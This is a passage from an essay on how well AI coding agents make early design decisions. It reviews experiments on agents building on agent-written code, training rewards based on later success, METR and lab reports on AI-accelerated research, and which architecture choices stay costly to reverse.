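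The 1,377 tasks came from four benchmarks and covered 78 code repositories and ten programming languages. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the model built on agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks on which all four models' rewritten functions met the conditions.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
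| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The FeatBench row has 16 tasks, so a change of 12.5 points is two tasks. Adding up the published counts for each model's full set of tasks gives an overall loss of about 5 points across roughly 2,560 pairs. The average loss was largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

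To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined 405 pairs in which only one version led to success. Standard measures of the first change, such as its complexity and length, didn't predict which one. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty value. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise a 60% chance to about 73%.

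A judge model identified these changes in behaviour, and a human check confirmed its classification in 48 of 50 cases. The changes explain only some of the failures. In 262 cases, only the human version succeeded and the agent's functions differed in more than style. The difference usually remained after the second task, but the judge traced the failed test to it in 20.6% of these cases, and the cause is unknown in 74.4% of them.

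### Hard-to-maintain code or inherited errors?

Both experiments include agent code that passes its tests, but Patel and colleagues find a loss of about 5 points and Pan and colleagues find almost none. Their choices of cases could account for much of the difference.

| | SWE-Maintain | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited agent code | One or two complete changes, correct or not | Rewritten functions that pass all existing tests |
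| Link to the next task | None in 55 of 200 later tasks | The next task depends on the rewritten functions |
| Code that already does part of the next task | Kept, unless it solves the whole task | Excluded if it passes any of the new tests |
| Longest sequence | Three changes | Two changes |
| Main measure | New task solved, with and without all earlier tests | New task solved and existing tests still pass |

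SWE-Maintain includes later tasks that are unrelated to the agent's earlier change. Awkward code in that change can't make those tasks much harder, so including them pulls the estimate towards zero. SWE-Maintain's treatment of partial solutions also favours the agent's code, while CodeThread excludes them, which biases its estimate against that code. CodeThread used older models too, which may have written worse code.

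Both designs favour the developers' code in other ways. Most of the later tests come from projects that already contained the developers' version, so they may depend on its function names or its way of reporting errors. An agent's code could fail these tests because it checks inputs more strictly, even if the stricter check is reasonable. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched inputs, though agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task when they inherited only incorrect behaviour. Models may also have seen the developers' code during pretraining.

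The evidence so far suggests that inherited errors are the main cost, if these include behavioural differences that the first set of tests missed. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares clean and messy versions of the same six repositories, with the same behaviour and architecture. Across 660 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, messy code didn't change the share of tests passed. On clean code, agents used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files they had already edited 34% less often. The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define clean code, but finding no effect on success does little to help sell it. The result also fits the very weak link that Orlanski and colleagues found between tangled code and success at the next stage.

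*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, found no reliable evidence that human developers extended AI-assisted code more or less efficiently than code written without AI, though people may respond differently from agents.

Even so, a change can pass its tests and be badly designed. In one SWE-Maintain project, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the current task used them. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. The agent's version then failed 8 of 10 tests on the third task because later code relied on the shared definitions. The comparison put the agent at a disadvantage, since the developers wrote that later code with their own definitions available, but fixing the whole file was still the safer choice.

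A decisive experiment would use later tasks that always build on the earlier change, and start them from four versions of it:

- the developers' code;
- the agent's code, after it has passed all existing tests;
- the agent's code with its structure unchanged but its behaviour corrected to match the developers';
- code by a second human developer who hasn't seen the original.

If correcting the behaviour closed the gap, inherited errors would be the cause. If the gap remained, the structure of the code would be the likelier explanation. The second developer's version would show whether agents write worse code or whether any code that differs from the original is at a disadvantage. In SWE-Maintain, 14.4% of the pairs in the last row of the table had different results. At that rate, detecting a three-point gap with the usual statistical standards would take about

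n = 0.144 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,250

pairs for each comparison, which is well within reach.

### How early choices spread

An agent that copies surrounding code will repeat a poor choice as readily as a good one. In *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents added a function to a small web application and had to choose between two acceptable ways of doing something, such as sending an ID as a number or as text. The hidden tests accepted both. Four agents made 5,625 attempts in total across six such choices and four open-source projects.

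With no relevant examples in the code, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 attempts. When all the existing functions did the opposite, the agents followed them, also in 359 of 360. This was partly obedience, because the agents had been told in this part of the experiment to follow the code's conventions. But they hadn't been told which conventions mattered, and they gave far more weight to nearby code. They adopted the less usual option in 347 of 360 attempts when three files for the same type of record used it, but in only 13 when the three files handled a different type of record. In one test, moving two examples to different files raised adoption from 0 of 15 attempts to 15 of 15.

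Copying of this kind could make an early decision hard to reverse. If the clinic start-up's first few booking functions write directly to the billing tables, later agents will probably do the same, and each new function makes the two harder to separate. A written rule can stop the copying. When all the existing code conflicted with the new choice, agents succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts with a rule that stated that choice and gave it priority, compared with 38 of 60 with a code example and none without guidance. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's standing instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

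These were small choices, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether either option made later work easier. But their results imply that the measured harm from an early design depends partly on the instructions later agents receive. The start-up could keep its old database code and have agents write new functions differently, if somebody notices the problem and writes the rule.

### Using later success as a reward

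A training program could let an agent make a change, give the resulting code to another agent for the next task, and reward the first agent for the second one's success. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, have tried something similar within single tasks. Their program returns to as many as four decisions in a rollout, tries a different action at each and continues to the end. The credit for the original action is

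credit = final reward of the original attempt − final reward of the alternative

If the original attempt passes its tests and the alternative fails, the action gets +1. If both pass, it gets zero. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for ordinary group-relative training. The extra attempts raised the computation from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, but ordinary training reached 36.7% when it ran for equally long. Comparing alternatives can therefore be worth the extra computation, at least when the program can restore the environment exactly and the outcome arrives within about 50 actions.

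In group-relative training, the program wouldn't need the developers' code for comparison, because its result is the same for every rollout in a group and cancels out when the group's average is subtracted. Suppose two agents' changes lead to later success rates of 75% and 25%, and the developers' code leads to 50%. The paired differences are +25 and −25 points. Subtracting the two agents' average, also 50%, gives the same numbers. The developers' code is still useful for measuring how good the agents' code is, but not for ranking their attempts.

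Most of the computation would go to the later runs. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes about one pass through 1,700 training tasks, which comes to 13,600 rollouts at eight per task. Testing each resulting change with four later runs would add 54,400, making the total five times as large. Coding runs are already resource-intensive because, as *Rufus-Air* (2026) notes, each reward requires an isolated test environment and a test run after tens to hundreds of tool calls.

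Four runs would also give a very noisy score. If the chance of later success is near 50%, the standard error is 25 points, while the effects in these experiments are around 5 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. Training can average over many tasks, but this only helps if the same kind of design choice keeps coming up.

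Early failures would waste many of these runs. If all eight agents in a group fail the first task, and later runs succeed only 1.9% of the time, as in SWE-Maintain, there is an 86% chance that all eight later runs fail too and the group provides no training signal. A reward that uses less compute would first check whether earlier tests still pass, since failures there account for most of the measured harm, and run the later tasks only if they do. This would teach agents to avoid breaking things, which is valuable, but it wouldn't teach them much about architecture.

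These experiments are very far from testing a multi-year decision. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and its sequences stop after three changes. If each of the start-up's ten engineers completes two changes a week, the shared database will have affected up to 3,120 changes after three years. The loss in SWE-Maintain grew between the second and third tasks, but two data points are too few to project a trend over thousands of changes.

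Researchers could test technical decisions more directly by comparing two architectures instead of two authors. Agents could build the booking software once with a shared database and once with separate services, then work through the same few hundred requests on each version. Within weeks, this would show how much work changes take under each design. As in SlopCodeBench, the result would depend on which requests the researchers chose.

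## What is observed inside AI laboratories and software firms

Experiments on small programs can isolate the effect of one early decision, but companies already use agents for work whose consequences people have to deal with. AI laboratories and software firms report that agents are completing much more work than before. People at these organizations still choose most of that work, and agents have done much less well on tasks that involve deciding what is worth doing.

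### METR's tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues based METR's November update on publicly available models, the newest of which have a time horizon of about one working week. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, so the longest horizon has apparently grown more than sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the task suites differ and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without METR's data.

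The update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if a design can be competent but not worth a researcher's time.

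Designing an evaluation resembles prioritisation, because the designer must decide which question is worth answering. But the scores record only what METR's researchers thought of a design, and people learn whether an evaluation is useful only after running it on several models. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so interpreting a count of zero requires knowing how often a METR employee's first proposal would pass.

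In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used what was probably the same kind of task in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, with a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. The evaluation also included a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Speedrun entries can be compared by training time, but an argument has no later result to check it against, so it can only be judged by other people's opinions.

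Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The horizon can therefore keep doubling at the expected rate without anyone knowing how fast judgement is improving.

### Anthropic's faster progress

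METR also looked at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and internal surveys. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it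 would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic had also denied a few of its data requests. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive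 and could help other developers go faster.

Some of the published evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get.

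Naam argues that much of the speed-up came instead from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend money on staff, data and experiments. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are redacted, so the public can't decide between the two explanations.

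The index's most important limit for technical judgement is that it covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR's estimate of a doubling likewise applies to "well-specified tasks". Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions matter less, though there were signs that these would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So progress can evidently double while people still make the main decisions.

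### Who sets the priorities

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It said people still set its research priorities. In November, OpenAI wrote in an update, *Research acceleration*, that humans are "still central to AI development". The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

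The update reports how often agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success roughly doubled in seven months, but from a low level. An agent with a time horizon of a week should complete a three-hour task well over half the time. Part of the gap may arise because METR times generally skilled people, while Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A week's work for METR's testers could then take an OpenAI researcher about four hours, which would explain most of the difference.

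This explanation works less well at higher reliability. Naam calculated that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, though the size of that allowance is uncertain. Agents at work seem to fail on short tasks more often than expected from their benchmark scores.

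Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Zvi, a blogger who covers AI, quotes this projection as consistent with METR's findings. But an agent can lead a project that somebody else chose, so a rising index could mean that agents are carrying out more of the plans that people write.

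In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's scientists and engineers, and reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of progress. By early November, the company had told investors that it might "imminently" reach that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The threshold measures the speed of progress, so a laboratory could cross it without an AI system that can decide what the laboratory should study.

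### What happens when agents do whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

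The original authors were unusually well qualified to judge the work because they had spent months on the same questions. But they may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the study separates two abilities that most benchmarks combine. An agent may be able to write the code, run the experiments and produce a paper without producing research that specialists accept.

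Software firms offer a more favourable example. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, was originally written in the language Zig. Porting it to another language, Rust, took 11 days with the help of AI agents. The choice of programming language is normally a clear example of an architecture decision, because every line of code depends on it. If a team can reverse this choice in less than two weeks, many smaller choices should be reversible too.

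However, a port is unusually well suited to agents, because the old program already defines what the new one has to do and tests can compare the two within minutes. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so the developers probably had more access to AI than most firms. The port shows that agents can make rewriting fast, but eleven days is too short to show whether the new version is easier to maintain or whether Rust was the better choice.

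Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development more broadly. According to a summary MIT Sloan published in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both percentages applied to the same team, it would be doing more than twice as much coding per release as before (2.8 / 1.3).

Poor prioritisation could produce this pattern, because teams that can write code easily may build things that nobody needs. The pattern could also arise if people take as long as before to review and test each release, or if each release now contains more features. Downloads also depend on how many potential users there are and whether they hear about the software. The result does show that writing code was not the only limit on how much useful software people produced.

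### Does judgement lag because feedback is slow?

One reading of these observations is that agents are weakest where training provides the least feedback, such as in choosing research directions. On this view, agents will keep improving at carrying out plans, and people will have to supply the judgement until somebody finds a source of feedback on long-term decisions.

The results fit this reading well. In METR's tests and in the two research projects, agents did better at the technical work than at producing something specialists valued.

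Besides slow feedback, these tasks share a reliance on expert opinion, which is expensive and often inconsistent, but not slow. METR's researchers could score an evaluation design soon after reading it, and the original authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected the results without waiting years. The philosophical arguments have no later outcome to wait for. A developer could train a model on the reviewers' verdicts now, but the model would then learn to satisfy the reviewers, who may be wrong about what will prove useful.

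OpenAI's results by type of work are also hard to explain by delayed feedback alone. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents did worst on this code even though a team can test it within hours. The tasks may have differed in length, and good code may have to suit later changes that no immediate test covers. A simpler explanation is that the agents didn't know enough about a large and unfamiliar system.

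Missing information could also explain some failures of judgement. A research lead knows which ideas her laboratory tried last year, which colleague distrusts a certain dataset and how much computing power will be free in March. An agent without this knowledge may propose a sensible experiment that the team has already run. Giving it better records would help immediately, without new training.

The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task is further evidence against the strongest version of this reading, that slow feedback stops judgement from improving. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in about a year, much less time than it takes to learn whether most research directions were good. They may have improved through general ability, or through training on related tasks with faster feedback. Models trained on citation counts have also learned to predict a slow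 outcome from old records. Slow feedback probably still makes judgement harder to train.

None of these observations covers an agent's decision over several years, so the evidence that agents lack good judgement comes from tasks that people could assess quickly. It is unknown whether agents are even worse at decisions that take three years to judge, or only as bad as most people.

### Does cheap rewriting make foresight unnecessary?

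The other reading is that good foresight matters less now because architecture decisions are easier to reverse. If agents can rebuild a system in days, a team can choose quickly, see what goes wrong and choose again. It could even build two versions and compare them, which would partly show what would have happened under the other choice. An agent would then need to be good at trying things and noticing problems, which developers already know how to train.

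Anthropic's progress gives this argument some support. METR did not identify human direction of research as a bottleneck, even though agents had greatly increased the amount of work to direct. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity to giving them ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. A researcher with that much extra time could pursue a poor idea, abandon it and still finish sooner than a colleague without the extra time who chose well at first.

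A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance that the clinic-software start-up chooses the wrong design, R the cost of replacing it, and D the damage it does before the company has replaced it. Then

expected cost of a mistake = p × (D + R)

Suppose p is 40%, and a month of careful study by one engineer would halve it. The accompanying table gives invented costs in engineer-months.

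| Situation | D | R | Expected cost without study | Saved by the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rewrite the code, and the mistake is noticed late | 6 | 12 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Agents rewrite the code, and the mistake is noticed late | 6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Agents rewrite the code, and the mistake is noticed early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the study saves far more than the month it takes. Once agents do the rewriting, it saves only slightly more time than it takes, and if the company also notices the mistake early, it is no longer worthwhile. Using agents to rewrite code lowers R, but D depends mainly on feedback delay, because a company has no reason to replace a design until it knows the design is causing problems. Fast agents shorten that delay for faults that appear when the code changes, but not for those that depend on customers.

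Experiments are also less cheap than code. Cotra uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and the computing power available for experiments, E:

rate of progress ∝ √(L × E)

If E stays the same, ten times as much labour gives only about 3.2 times as much progress. Researchers at OpenAI were asked what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A laboratory that uses its largest computing cluster for a month on a poor idea can't recover that time, even though it can rewrite the code. Good judgement about which experiments to run may become more valuable as agents supply more ideas to test on the same machines.

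The agents also cost money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Eleven days at the higher rate would cost about $253,000, which is more than many start-ups could spend to correct one decision. Prices may fall, so this objection could weaken quickly.

Finally, a rewrite can introduce new errors. Agents that build on their own code often break features that used to work, as SWE-Milestone showed. When code is ported, thorough tests catch many of these errors. But the start-up's hastily written scheduling code probably has few tests, and perhaps nobody remembers why some of its odd rules exist. An agent could rewrite it in a day, and the company might then spend months finding out what the old version did correctly.

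### Data and interfaces that stay costly to change

The argument that code is easy to rewrite is harder to apply to data formats, because a company can replace its code without recovering information that it never stored. Suppose the start-up's appointment records identify practitioners only by name. After three years, a clinic with two practitioners called Dr Lee wants to know how many patients each has treated. An agent can take minutes to write a program that converts the old records, but they don't show which Dr Lee saw which patient. Old staff rotas might settle some cases, but the information is lost for the rest.

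Converting records is also riskier than converting code. If a new version of the program fails, the company can go back to the old one. But after a week of clinics making bookings in the new format, going back may mean losing those bookings or converting them by hand. The company can reduce this risk by writing records in both formats for a while and comparing the results. Agents can build such a system quickly, but the company still has to run it long enough to catch rare errors, such as those that appear only when a clinic closes its accounts for the year.

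Public interfaces are the rules other companies' programs follow to communicate with a product. Suppose a clinic's accounting program collects invoices from the start-up every night and is written to handle exactly one practitioner per invoice. When the start-up begins to allow two, its agents can update its code the same afternoon. The company that makes the accounting program also has to update it, and may have no reason to hurry. Some programs will also rely on behaviour that the start-up never promised, such as the order in which invoices arrive.

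The accounting firm will have agents too, and the start-up could keep the old interface and use a small program to translate between the old and new formats. Both would considerably reduce the work. But the translator has to leave something out when it puts two practitioners into a field that holds one, and each old version still in use needs testing and security updates. Clinics may also require a person to approve any change that affects patient records. When many organisations have to change at once, the change takes as long as the slowest of them needs, however fast the code can be written.

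| Decision at the start-up | What agents could redo quickly | What would stay costly |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | Code that has good tests | Finding behaviour that no test covers |
| One shared database or separate services | The code, and a program to move the records | Moving records while clinics are using them |
| Which details to store for each appointment | The format | Recovering details that nobody stored |
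| Public interface | The start-up's own side of it | Changes to other companies' programs |
| What to build first | A feature that was left out | Winning back customers who left in the meantime |

The Bun port belongs in the first row. A port changes a program's internals and is meant to keep its behaviour the same, so its users should have little to change. The Bun port is good evidence that choices hidden inside a program are becoming easier to reverse, but it provides little evidence about choices that outsiders depend on.

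Prioritisation, in the last row, benefits least from code being easy to rewrite. If agents can build five features in the time one used to take, the start-up has less need to choose between them. But every feature takes up customers' attention and has to keep working with the others, and the flat downloads that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found suggest that extra code doesn't reliably attract extra users. The start-up can delete an unwanted feature in a minute, but it can't recover the time it lost, during which a competitor may have signed up a major customer.
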